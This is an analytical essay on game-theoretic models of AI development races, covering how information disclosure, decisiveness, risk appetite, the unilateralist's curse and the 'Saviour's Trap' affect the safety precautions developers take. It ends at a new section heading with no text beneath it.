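A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between the competitors, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

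Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures the spread of capability relative to the most a team can gain by cutting safety. At µ = 3, teams' capabilities can differ by up to three times that gain. At µ = 0.5, a team can overcome any capability gap by taking enough risk.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three settings. The examples below have two teams and e = 0.5.

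Suppose first that no team knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues think this is close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Both teams choose the same safety level, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es. But lowering safety also adds a disaster risk of ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at s = µ/(2e). If that value is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. At e = 0.5, they take no risk once µ reaches 1.

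If each team knows only its own capability, a team with capability x wins with probability x/µ. A strong team loses more by cutting corners than a weak one does, because it endangers a victory it would probably have had anyway. The equilibrium safety level is x/(1 + e), up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.5, a team with a capability of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 1.5 or more takes no risk.

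When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses its safety level, s, based on its lead, Δ. To overtake, the follower must choose a safety level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The follower therefore does better by overtaking when s is greater than Δ/e. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the highest safety level at which the follower has no reason to overtake, or complete safety if its lead is at least e.

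With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. The follower would have to cut its own safety level to 0.2 to match the leader, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to it, the same as letting the leader win. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4, which would be worth more to it than the 0.3 it would get by losing. The probability of disaster is 90 per cent with a lead of 0.05 and zero with a lead of 0.5.

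Averaging over all the capabilities that the two teams might have gives the overall probability of disaster in each setting.

| µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.8% | 5% |

(The formula that Armstrong and colleagues print for private information at low µ does not match the integral from which it comes. The table uses the integral.)

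Risk is lowest in every row when teams have no information about capability. Public information is safer than private information when µ, the spread of capability relative to the gain from cutting safety, is low, but more dangerous when µ is above about 1.67. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, so a reckless team can win only if both teams are weak. The chance of that is proportional to 1/µ². When capabilities are public, a reckless team can win whenever the two teams are close in capability, however strong they are. The chance of that is roughly proportional to 1/µ, so it shrinks more slowly as µ grows.

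Greater enmity (e) lowers the value of µ above which public information is more dangerous than private information. That value is 2.5 when e = 0.2 and about 1.4 when e = 0.9. At e = 1, public information is never safer than private information. When µ is high, adding teams widens the difference in risk. At µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk with private information from 3 to about 1 per cent, because the best of five teams is rarely weak, but raises the risk with public information from 10 to 22 per cent, because the top two teams are more often close in capability.

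Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas support a narrower claim, since at µ = 1 in the table, publishing what each team already knows about itself lowers the risk from 56 to 42 per cent. Their policy advice fits the formulas better. They would encourage sharing where capability matters little and enmity is low, and secrecy elsewhere, but they warn that secrecy can undermine the trust that agreements need. Bova, Müller and Harack, in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give another reason to be cautious about secrecy. They extend the model with a pledge by all firms to donate part of any enormous profits, and find that firms are often more willing to sign when they know everyone's capability.

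### When luck can decide the winner

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins, so even the slightest cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead use the same rule as Roussel and colleagues, which allows a state with a lower score to win by luck. If a state's score is higher by d, its odds of winning are exp(m × d), where m, the decisiveness of the race, is 1/σ. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as m grows without limit the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues. At m = 6, a state wins 65 per cent of the time if it is 0.1 ahead and 95 per cent of the time if it is 0.5 ahead.

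Luck matters most when rivals know they are equally capable. In the original model, two equal states abandon all precautions, because whichever is slightly less careful is certain to win. When luck also affects who wins, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a state's chance of winning by only mε/4. Winning is again worth es more than losing, and the added risk of disaster again lowers the state's expected payoff by ε/2, so both states settle at a safety level of s = 2/(me), up to a maximum of 1. At e = 0.5, the probability of disaster between two equal states is 80 per cent at m = 20, 60 per cent at m = 10, 20 per cent at m = 5, and zero at m = 4 or below.

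As decisiveness falls from a high level, so that luck matters more, the risk drops quickly if states can see each other's capability but slowly if they can't. When capability is hidden, the danger comes mostly from weak states, and the gap in capability between winner and loser is typically wide. A little luck barely changes who wins across a wide gap, so it barely changes how much safety the states give up.

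Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the result with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44. Public information is more dangerous than private information when m is above 6 and less dangerous when m is below 6, until the outcome of the race is close to random and both risks disappear. A race in which developers don't know even their own capability is always at least as safe as one with private information.

The two papers therefore agree about the extreme case but disagree about how much of the real world resembles it. Even in the extreme case, the harm from publicity can be small. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with no luck, for example, e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44 lie almost exactly on the borderline, and the probability of disaster is about 49 per cent whether information is public or private.

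Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, and make overall safety a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's levels. Giving the loser more weight reduces how much each state benefits from its own precautions and raises the risk. If no state knows any capability, e is 0.9 and both levels have equal weight, each state chooses a safety level 45 per cent lower than when only the winner's level counts, provided that neither level reaches the maximum. In simulations, the risk also rises with public information.

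No one has measured m for frontier AI. In *information in risky technology races*, a summary for general readers, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that leading AI laboratories regularly publish capability results and still invest significantly in safety research. They take this as evidence against the prediction of Armstrong and colleagues, but it is weak evidence because it does not show how much the laboratories would have invested if they had kept their results secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

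Decisiveness can change during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for an atomic bomb ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear what extra effort would achieve. By 1942, the United States could forecast how long the remaining work would take. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that disclosing capabilities is most useful early, while progress is uncertain, and most dangerous near the end. In 2023, they regarded AI as still at the uncertain stage. If developers can now predict more reliably what additional computing power will bring, the case for disclosure is weaker.

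### Missiles and satellites

Emery-Xu and colleagues apply the model to several historical races, including the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the United States hurried to build its own. When it learned in 1961 that its estimates were wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure of the real numbers might have prevented the race.

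Later events do not fit this explanation well. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it learned that it was ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues also acknowledge in a note that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it became apparent that Germany would lose the war. Accurate information about a rival may not slow a programme once there are other reasons to continue it.

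The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 illustrates the opposite danger. It revealed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race. President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed American satellite project, and the United States launched its first satellite four months after Sputnik. These cases suggest that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate the model. The missile case is also more about how many weapons were built than about precautions against an accident.

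### Progress that rivals see late

Capability is fixed in both models, and each team chooses its safety level once. When developers can respond to each other over time, information also lets each of them notice that a rival has sped up. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay to their model of two firms that can race or keep pace with safety. A new AI model stays internal for a period L before the firm deploys it. It earns profits, creates risk and becomes visible to the other firm only after deployment.

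A firm that secretly starts racing can build up a lead until its rival reacts. If safety advances at a fraction g of the maximum speed and the rival takes time L to react, the lead is (1 − g)L. If the hazard is too low, pacing fails however short the delay is, and if it is high enough, pacing can survive any delay. At intermediate hazard levels, pacing is an equilibrium only up to a maximum delay.

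Their formulas show how short that maximum can be. Suppose a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits by 40 per cent a year, its rival's development lowers them by 20 per cent, safety advances at half the maximum speed, and firms discount future profits by 25 per cent a year. Suppose also that the hazard is constant once capability passes the safety threshold.

| Annual hazard above the safety threshold | Longest delay at which pacing is an equilibrium |
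|---|---|
| 10.5% | 4 months |
| 11% | 8 months |
| 12% | 17 months |
| 15% | 4 years |

In the first row, two firms that each kept new models internal for six months could not sustain a slower pace, although both would prefer it to a race. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, outside experts who track a firm's internal research, could shorten the delay. One candidate is METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Revealing internal capability helps here because a firm is less tempted to speed up if its rival will soon notice and respond. The model of Armstrong and colleagues does not include this effect.

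Faster detection of whether a rival has stopped does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, where firms choose when to stop permanently, very slow detection allows an equilibrium in which both race until disaster strikes. But when each firm is only moderately confident that its rival is willing to stop at all, somewhat faster detection can remove an equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm would then rather wait for confirmation that the other has stopped. The early-stopping equilibrium returns once detection is fast enough.

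### Benchmarks, compute and safety practice

Developers can reveal their capability by publishing their results on benchmark tests or figures for the computing power they use. These correspond to different quantities in the models. Computing power is an input to capability, c. A benchmark result is closer to the score, c − s, because it depends on what a developer has achieved by a certain date. A rival that sees only a high result therefore can't tell whether it came from great capability or skipped precautions.

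Either kind of figure is most likely to reduce risk if it reveals a wide gap, or if luck still plays a large part in who succeeds. It is most likely to increase risk if it reveals a narrow gap in a decisive race. A rule requiring all developers to publish such figures would have both effects, because it would discourage distant followers and put pressure on those close to the front. Publishing the methods behind a result also helps followers catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying brought the Soviet bomb forward by a year or two.

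They also note that their model fixes in advance who knows what, whereas real developers choose what to reveal. A developer with a large lead may disclose it to deter rivals, while one that is behind may stay silent or, like Khrushchev, exaggerate its capability. The figures developers choose to release therefore give a distorted picture of the gaps between them.

Disclosing safety practice can remove a risk that remains when developers publish only their capabilities. In the earlier example with public capabilities, e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the probability of disaster is 60 per cent. The leader takes that risk because the follower might undercut it. If, before the leader chooses, the follower adopts a safety level of 0.85 that it cannot later lower and the leader can verify, the leader can choose complete safety and still win. The leader's payoff then rises from 0.4 to 1. The follower's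 rises from 0.2 to 0.5, because it would have lost anyway and now loses to a safe rival.

In this example, the follower has to make the commitment. If the leader discloses its safety level first and the follower then responds, the leader still can't go above 0.4 without inviting the follower to overtake. The follower's commitment must also be binding, and whether others can believe it depends on the follower's honesty. A published policy that the follower can revise next month would not remove the leader's reason to cut corners.

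Disclosure can also reveal that a rival is being careless. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that unsafe choices depended partly on what rivals had done, and recommends better transparency and monitoring to reduce the pressure to match unsafe conduct. Transparency can do this when developers wrongly suspect each other of cutting corners, but confirming a correct suspicion gives a careful developer a reason to protect itself by becoming less careful.

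## Different appetites for risk and different beliefs about the danger

Two developers with equal technology and full information about each other may still choose differently, because one accepts a risk that the other refuses. There are three possible reasons, which are easy to confuse:

- They may differ in how good they think victory would be compared with how bad a catastrophe would be.
- They may differ in how likely they think a catastrophe is.
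- They may differ in risk aversion, which is a dislike of uncertainty itself. A risk-averse developer would rather lose 5 for certain than face a 10 per cent chance of losing 50, although the average loss is the same.

The history of the atomic bomb shows the difference between an appetite for risk and a belief about the danger. Polborn (2025) recounts in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that in 1942, physicists on the Manhattan Project worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, at first thought that a Nazi victory would be better than any chance of that happening. He later settled on a limit of about three in a million, above which he would have stopped the project. That limit reflected his appetite for risk, or how he weighed victory against human survival. The physicists' estimate, which came out slightly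 below the limit, was a belief about the danger.

Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the probability so precisely, because the main uncertainty was whether the physicists had chosen the right model. The designers of an early hydrogen bomb chose a wrong one, and its yield was two and a half times what they had calculated. If Compton had allowed a 1 per cent chance that the reassuring calculation was wrong and the atmosphere would ignite, his own limit would have required him to stop.

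The distinction matters for policy because evidence can correct a mistaken belief. A developer that underestimates the danger may slow down after seeing results from better tests, but one that already understands and accepts the danger may not.

### One reckless developer in the RAND model

In the RAND model, two identical countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if D, the expected gain from racing against a restrained rival, is greater than c, the expected loss from the added risk of disaster. They are in a coordination game if D is smaller. Now suppose the countries disagree about the danger. Both have D = 2, as in the earlier example, and both think they would lose 50 in a disaster. Country 1 puts the added probability of disaster from racing at 10 per cent, so its c is 5. Country 2 puts it at 2 per cent, so its c is 1.

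| Choices | Country 1 (c = 5) | Country 2 (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| Country 1 restrains, Country 2 races | −1 | 7 |
| Country 1 races, Country 2 restrains | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 1 | 5 |

Country 2 does better by racing whatever Country 1 does. Country 1 would hold back if Country 2 did, but it knows that Country 2 will race, and in that case it gets 1 by racing and −1 by holding back. Both countries racing is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual restraint. One country with D greater than its own c is enough to produce this result, however cautious the other is.

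Country 2 could reach the same position with the same belief as Country 1 if it valued victory more. If coming first were worth 30 to it instead of 10, its D would be 7, which is greater than a c of 5. Risk aversion can also determine whether a country prefers to race. Suppose that racing brings a 10 per cent chance of losing 15, an average loss of 1.5. A country that cares only about average outcomes will race, because 1.5 is less than 2. A country that would give up as much as 3 to avoid the danger acts as if c were 3 and prefers mutual restraint.

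Once its rival is racing, a country faces the same danger whether or not it races too, but racing improves its chance of coming first. Even a very risk-averse country would therefore race.

Abraham and colleagues argue that a shared assessment of the danger could align the countries' incentives. In the unequal case, the assessment must be shared because better evidence changes nothing if it persuades only Country 1. Cooperation may survive if Country 1 is unsure what Country 2 believes, because Country 1 still needs to be only a little more than 40 per cent sure that Country 2 will show restraint.

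As with identical countries, the result assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer added enough danger, Country 1 would hold back even against a reckless rival. The race would still be dangerous, even with one careful participant.

### Weakest-link risk with a prize

Economists call a shared risk a weakest-link risk when the least careful player alone determines it. A sea wall is an example, because water comes in at the lowest stretch however high the rest is. The economist Jack Hirshleifer studied such cases in 1983 and, as Polborn reports, found that people provide considerably more of a shared good when the smallest contribution determines how much everyone gets. With an ordinary shared good, each person can leave the work to others, but a person who builds a lower stretch of sea wall reduces the protection for everyone, including themselves.

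Weakest-link risk on its own therefore encourages care. Polborn studies what happens when players also compete for a prize and care makes the prize harder to win. The model works as follows:

1. Each developer chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. This is its recklessness, r. Looser restrictions cost nothing directly.
2. Somewhere there is a level of recklessness that causes a catastrophe, but nobody knows where. If the most reckless developer chooses r, the probability of catastrophe is F(r), which rises with r.
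3. If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete. Each wins with a probability equal to its own r^α divided by the sum of r^α for all developers. The larger α is, the more the contest favours the strongest technology. At α = 2, a developer that is twice as reckless as its only rival wins 80 per cent of the time.
4. A catastrophe gives every developer −1. Losing safely gives 0, and winning gives π, which can differ between developers.

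A developer with π = 0.1 would accept one extra percentage point of catastrophe risk in exchange for a chance of winning that is ten points higher. A developer with π = 1 would be indifferent between a safe defeat and a coin toss between victory and catastrophe. Polborn thinks almost everyone would refuse that coin toss.

The number π combines a developer's desire to win, its fear of losing and any risk aversion. If the developer values winning at W, losing at L and catastrophe at C, then π = (W − L)/(L − C). With W = 10, L = 0 and C = −100, π is 0.1. If the developer comes to see losing as much worse, so that L falls to −45, π rises to 1 even though W and C are unchanged. Fear of a rival winning can therefore make a developer as reckless as a strong desire to win.

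In equilibrium, all developers choose the same level of recklessness, even if their values of π are very different. Because the most reckless developer determines the risk, a more careful one can loosen its restrictions and improve its chance of winning without adding to the danger, and it does so until it is equally reckless.

Once all developers are at the same level, none wants to become more careful alone, since it would lose ground without making anyone safer. One might still want to become less careful, which would improve its chance of winning but raise the probability of catastrophe for everyone. The most reckless developer, the one with the highest π, is the most willing to accept that tradeoff. Whether a level can be an equilibrium therefore depends only on whether that developer is content to stay there.

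### A worked example

Suppose there are two developers, with α = 2 and F(r) = r, so that recklessness is the probability of catastrophe. If both start at recklessness r and one increases its recklessness by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/(2r). Winning is worth π if there is no catastrophe, so the expected gain is (1 − r)πε/(2r). The added catastrophe risk is ε, and in a catastrophe the developer loses 1 plus the π/2 it would otherwise have expected from the prize, so the expected loss is ε(1 + π/2).

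The lowest stable level is where gain and loss are equal. At π = 0.1, this happens when (1 − r)/r = 21, or r = 1/22. At π = 1, it happens when (1 − r)/r = 3, or r = 1/4.

| | Two cautious developers (π = 0.1 each) | One cautious (π = 0.1), one reckless (π = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest stable risk of catastrophe | 4.5% | 25% |
| Cautious developer's expected payoff | 0.002 | −0.21 |
| Reckless developer's expected payoff | – | 0.125 |
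| Payoffs if both kept the risk close to zero | 0.05 each | 0.05 and 0.5 |

Even when both developers are cautious, competition removes about 95 per cent of the 0.05 payoff that each would get if both kept the risk close to zero. Replacing one of them with a reckless developer raises the lowest stable risk from 4.5 to 25 per cent and leaves the cautious developer with a negative payoff, worse than the 0 it would get from losing a safe race.

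The cautious developer still keeps pace because, if it alone returned to complete safety, it would certainly lose the contest and still face a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe. Its payoff would fall from −0.21 to −0.25. The reckless developer would also gain from a binding limit on both, which would raise its payoff from 0.125 to almost 0.5. Its recklessness is partly a trait and partly a response to competition, which leaves room for an agreement, including one that pays it to join.

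The same formulas imply that the cautious developer would do better to withdraw before the other chose. The reckless developer would then be certain to win and have no reason to take any risk, so the cautious developer would get 0 instead of −0.21. The withdrawal would have to be irreversible, because a rival with a very safe and therefore weak technology would be easy to beat. The result also assumes that competition is the only reason to be reckless. A developer that wanted a powerful system for its own sake, or was impatient for profits, might still take risks without a rival.

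### Better and worse equilibria

The figures of 4.5 and 25 per cent are the lowest stable risks, not predictions. In the example, every higher common level is also an equilibrium, up to the greatest recklessness the technology allows. If each developer expects the other to be at 60 per cent, neither can reduce the risk by being more careful. The cautious and reckless developers both prefer the lowest stable level to any higher one, so they agree on which equilibrium is best.

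Polborn mentions Hirshleifer's argument that players in such games naturally settle on the best equilibrium, and notes that they will do so if they move in turn rather than simultaneously. Real developers observe and respond to each other, which favours this outcome, but they may see each other's precautions too late or not clearly enough to reach it.

A more decisive contest, meaning a higher α, raises the lowest stable risk. With two cautious developers, that risk is 4.5 per cent at α = 2, 19 per cent at α = 10 and 42 per cent at α = 30. If one of them is reckless, the figures are 25, 62.5 and 83 per cent. Polborn proves that if α is high enough, the only equilibrium is maximum recklessness, however little the developers value winning.

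Adding developers has the opposite effect in this model. As long as no π is above 1, two is the most dangerous number. At α = 2 and π = 0.1, going from two developers to five lowers the lowest stable risk from 4.5 to 3.0 per cent. With more rivals, a small increase in recklessness does less to improve a developer's chance of winning, but a catastrophe is just as bad for it as before. (With very high values of π, three developers can be worse than two, because the smaller expected share of the prize gives each less to lose.)

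This seems to contradict the models of Han and colleagues and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which more competitors make a race more dangerous. Part of the explanation is that the comparison holds the highest π fixed. If developers differ, each additional one might be more reckless than all the others. Suppose each developer has a 10 per cent chance of π = 1 and otherwise has π = 0.1, and they all learn each other's values before choosing. At α = 2, the lowest stable risk averages 8.4 per cent with two developers, 10.4 per cent with five and 9.8 per cent with ten. More developers reduce the reward for recklessness but also make it more likely that at least one is reckless, and the second effect can be stronger.

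The developers' equal recklessness also depends on the assumption that loosening restrictions costs nothing. If a stronger system requires costly investment, Polborn expects developers that value winning much less to stop short of the most eager ones. Training a frontier model is expensive, so a cautious developer might stay some way behind and act more safely itself, though this would not make the race safer.

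### Does the least careful developer really set the risk?

In Polborn's model, recklessness makes a developer's technology stronger, so a developer that is more reckless than its rivals is automatically ahead of them. The model therefore cannot represent a reckless developer with weak technology. To include one, suppose that the reckless developer (π = 1) is a follower that cannot build a system above a certain strength, however few precautions it takes. The leader is cautious (π = 0.1) and has no such limit. With α = 2 and F(r) = r as before, the results are as follows.

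| Highest catastrophe risk that the follower's technology can create | Lowest stable overall risk |
|---|---|
| 25% or more | 25% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 2% | 3.4% |

If the follower can build a sufficiently dangerous system, its attitude to risk determines the danger, as before. If the riskiest system it can build carries a 10 per cent risk, it builds that system, and the leader takes the same risk because doing so adds no danger. If the follower's limit is only 2 per cent, the leader determines the risk. The leader then wins about three times out of four, and the overall danger is slightly lower than with two equal and cautious developers.

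A careless follower therefore matters most if its technology could cause a catastrophe even when a stronger system exists elsewhere, and less if the leader's system can contain the follower's. A large capability gap gives only temporary protection if the follower can copy the leader's methods or catch up a year later. The calculation also leaves out the extra danger from a follower that understands its technology less well than the leader does, as in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

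In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, only the winner's precautions count, so a careless developer matters only if it wins or frightens the leader into taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the loser's precautions, so in their model a careless loser adds to the danger too.

In a weakest-link model, the danger is also completely shared, so a level of recklessness that is safe for one developer is safe for all. A second reckless developer then adds no risk. But if each system can fail for its own reasons, every additional system brings a new chance of disaster, and a careful developer can reduce the total risk by not building one.

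A comment beneath *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that this can make a pause the only equilibrium. We can see when by adding to the essay's model the possibility that the loser's system still causes a disaster. Each side's system is misaligned (it pursues goals its builders did not intend) with probability p, and if the loser's system is misaligned, it causes a disaster with probability l. Winning is worth 1, losing −1 and disaster −k, and each side has an even chance of winning if both build. If its rival builds, a side does better to pause when p is greater than 1/(kl). With k = 9 and l = 0.5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below 10 per cent and a coordination game when p is between 10 and about 22 per cent. Above that, each side pauses whatever the other does. If the loser's system can never cause a disaster, this last range disappears.

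A reckless rival draws a cautious developer into the race most easily when the cautious developer's entry adds no danger. If entry does add danger, the cautious developer has a selfish reason to stay out, but the risk from the reckless one remains.

### When developers disagree about the danger

A mistaken belief can have the same effect as a high π. In the two-developer example, suppose a cautious developer with π = 0.1 underestimates the probability of catastrophe by a factor of 5.5. At the lowest common level where it is content to stay, it thinks the risk is 4.5 per cent, but the true risk is 25 per cent. An outside observer could not tell it from a developer that understood the danger and had π = 1.

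Mistakes of this kind can cause harm even if nobody is selfish and there is no prize. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers several people or organisations, each of which can start a project that will affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, and each goes ahead if it estimates that the project will do more good than harm, but their estimates contain random errors. If the project is harmful and each has probability p of wrongly judging it beneficial, the probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where N is the number able to act.

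If each judge independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 19 per cent with two judges, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when the judges' estimates are accurate on average, because the most optimistic judge determines what happens, and the most optimistic estimate tends to be further from the truth in a larger group.

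Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that uranium might produce an explosive chain reaction. He at first vowed to tell no one, and others may have noticed the same thing and also kept quiet. After war broke out, he decided that the danger of a German bomb outweighed the danger of disclosure, and he set off Britain's bomb project by confiding in colleagues. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether his decision was a mistake, but the case shows how one person, acting on their own estimate of the danger, can decide a matter for everyone.

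The curse also works in reverse when any one participant can block a joint project, such as a pause in AI development that must include all developers. If a pause would be beneficial and each of five developers has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will block it.

The 41 per cent figure depends on the developers' errors being independent. AI developers read much of the same research, hire from the same pool of people and use similar tests, so they are likely to share some mistakes. If all five relied entirely on the same evaluation, the chance that at least one wrongly went ahead would be only 10 per cent, but if the evaluation was wrong, all five would go ahead. If they shared only some errors, the chance would usually lie between 10 and 41 per cent. People who believe that AI can be developed safely may also be more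 likely to found AI companies, which would make each developer more likely than a randomly chosen judge to underestimate the danger.

### Lifting the curse

The simplest remedy is for the judges to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. Bostrom and colleagues point out that this can be slow, that spreading the information may itself be dangerous, and that people often still disagree after a full discussion.

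Judges can also correct for the curse without communicating. A judge's decision to act makes a difference only if all the others have declined, so each judge should consider what the project is likely to be worth if everyone else is more pessimistic. Careful bidders at an auction similarly bid less than their own estimate, because the winner is usually the bidder who overestimated the most. In one example, the values of possible projects and the errors in the estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. A single judge should act on any estimate above 0, but two judges should each require an estimate above 0.54, and four should each require one above 1.

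This correction is harder to apply in an AI race because a developer's conduct is poor evidence of its beliefs. A rival may hold back because it lacks computing power, or press ahead while thinking the technology very dangerous. To correct for the curse, developers would need to know each other's sincere estimates separately from their competitive choices.

The last remedy changes who decides without changing anyone's beliefs. Each judge keeps its own opinion but follows a common rule, such as deferring to existing laws and institutions. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, summarizes this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even letting the tallest person decide would work in principle, because height is unrelated to optimism.

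The choice of rule makes a large difference to five independent judges who are each right 90 per cent of the time.

| Rule | A harmful project goes ahead | A beneficial project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge can start it | 41% | Almost always |
| One judge, chosen in advance, decides | 10% | 90% |
| The majority decides | 0.9% | 99.1% |
| All must agree | 0.001% | 59% |

A majority vote does well here because independent errors tend to cancel out, but it would do much less to correct a mistake most of the judges share. It also works only if the losing side accepts the result, and a developer that expects to win a large prize has a reason to reject it.

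Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that society already controls the curse in many areas. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug molecule can reasonably pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch the harm. Markets even benefit when entrepreneurs pursue ideas that most people think worthless. In Armstrong's view, the curse matters most for unlikely but extreme disasters, poorly regulated areas and new technologies, and future AI involves all three.

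*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further, noting that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly support a general rule of conformity. This is a fair objection to discouraging independent action everywhere, but it is weaker when a decision could cause an irreversible catastrophe, because there would be no chance to learn from the mistake. Even then, a rule of conformity should not stop a developer from warning others or slowing down alone, since either act may correct an error that the rest of the group shares.

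### The developer that thinks it is safer

In the unilateralist's curse, a project is equally good or bad whoever carries it out. But AI developers often believe it matters who comes first, because they trust their own precautions more than their rivals'. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) shows how this belief can make a developer concerned about safety move earlier.

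The model has two countries, both of which care only about average payoffs. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability a, the system is safe and the country wins a prize V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise the system causes a disaster that costs each country R. (Tan uses other symbols and also allows the second country to receive a share of the prize.)

| | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
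| Deploy first | aV − (1 − a)R − I |
| Let the rival deploy first | −(1 − a)R |

The difference between the two payoffs is aV − I, which does not depend on R. A country that expects its rival to deploy otherwise will therefore deploy first whenever V is greater than I/a, however bad the disaster would be. If a = 0.8, I = 1, V = 5 and R = 20, deploying first gives −1 and coming second gives −4, so each country tries to be first even though it expects a net loss. Tan calls the range of prizes for which this happens the "suicide region". It grows with R, because a worse disaster makes deployment less worthwhile but does not make a country more willing to let its rival go first.

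The same cancellation occurs when the countries would suffer unequally from a disaster. Each country compares two of its own payoffs, and its own loss appears in both. A cost that falls only on the country that deploys does not cancel, so Tan proposes making that country liable. In the model, the penalty for an unsafe deployment would have to be 2R to make the country account fully for the harm to both sides. Tan acknowledges that nobody could put up such a sum against global ruin, so the proposal is more useful for accidents that society would survive.

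The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy when the country does not. In the example, if neither country deploys, both get 0, which is better than the −1 from deploying first. Two countries that each trusted the other to wait would both wait, and a larger R would give them a stronger reason to wait. Tan studies a race already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. In the RAND model, c likewise stops mattering to a country once it expects its rival to race. The cancellation therefore explains why fear of disaster may not stop a race between countries that distrust each other, but it does not show that such fear is useless.

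The probability of disaster also affects whether a country tries to deploy first. If the probability of avoiding disaster, a, falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the smallest prize for which a country would try to deploy first rises from 1.25 to 5, because a system that will probably fail is less likely to deliver the prize. A country's belief about how likely a disaster is can therefore restrain it even when its belief about how bad the disaster would be cannot.

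Now suppose each country thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If a country gives its own system probability a₁ of being safe and its rival's a lower probability a₂, its gain from deploying first becomes a₁V − I + R(a₁ − a₂). Tan calls the last term the saviour premium and the situation the Saviour's Trap. The worse the disaster would be, the more the country wants to keep its rival from making the decision.

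Let a₁ = 0.8, a₂ = 0.7 and I = 1. With R = 5, the premium is 0.5, and the smallest prize for which the country would try to go first falls from 1.25 to about 0.63. With R = 20, the premium is 2, which exceeds the deployment cost I, so the country would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to reduce the risk of disaster from 30 to 20 per cent.

This reasoning is sound if the rival is about to deploy and is less safe. But two countries cannot each be safer than the other. If both systems in fact have a 70 per cent chance of being safe, both countries hurry to prevent a danger that is the same whoever wins, and the haste leaves less time for the safety research that could reduce it. Tan presents the trap as a formal version of the unilateralist's curse, in which the most optimistic judge is wrong about the project. The mistake in the trap is different, because a developer can judge the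 overall danger correctly and still be wrong about how safe it is compared with its rival.

Tan reads public statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples of this reasoning. Such statements show that developers offer it as a justification, but not how much it affects the timing of their deployments. A company that wanted to win for other reasons would have the same incentive to describe itself as the safer choice.

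The trap affects what developers might learn from a "warning shot", an accident serious enough to alarm them but not to destroy them. Tan expects a warning shot to have little effect by itself, and to speed up the race if each developer still thinks it is the safer one. In the example, if an accident doubles a country's estimate of R from 5 to 10, the smallest prize for which it would try to go first falls from 0.63 to zero. But if the accident convinces the country that its own system is no safer than its rival's, with both at 70 per cent, the premium disappears and the smallest prize rises to 1.43. An independent comparison of the systems could have the same effect without an accident, if each developer would accept an unfavourable result.

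## Honest and dishonest developers

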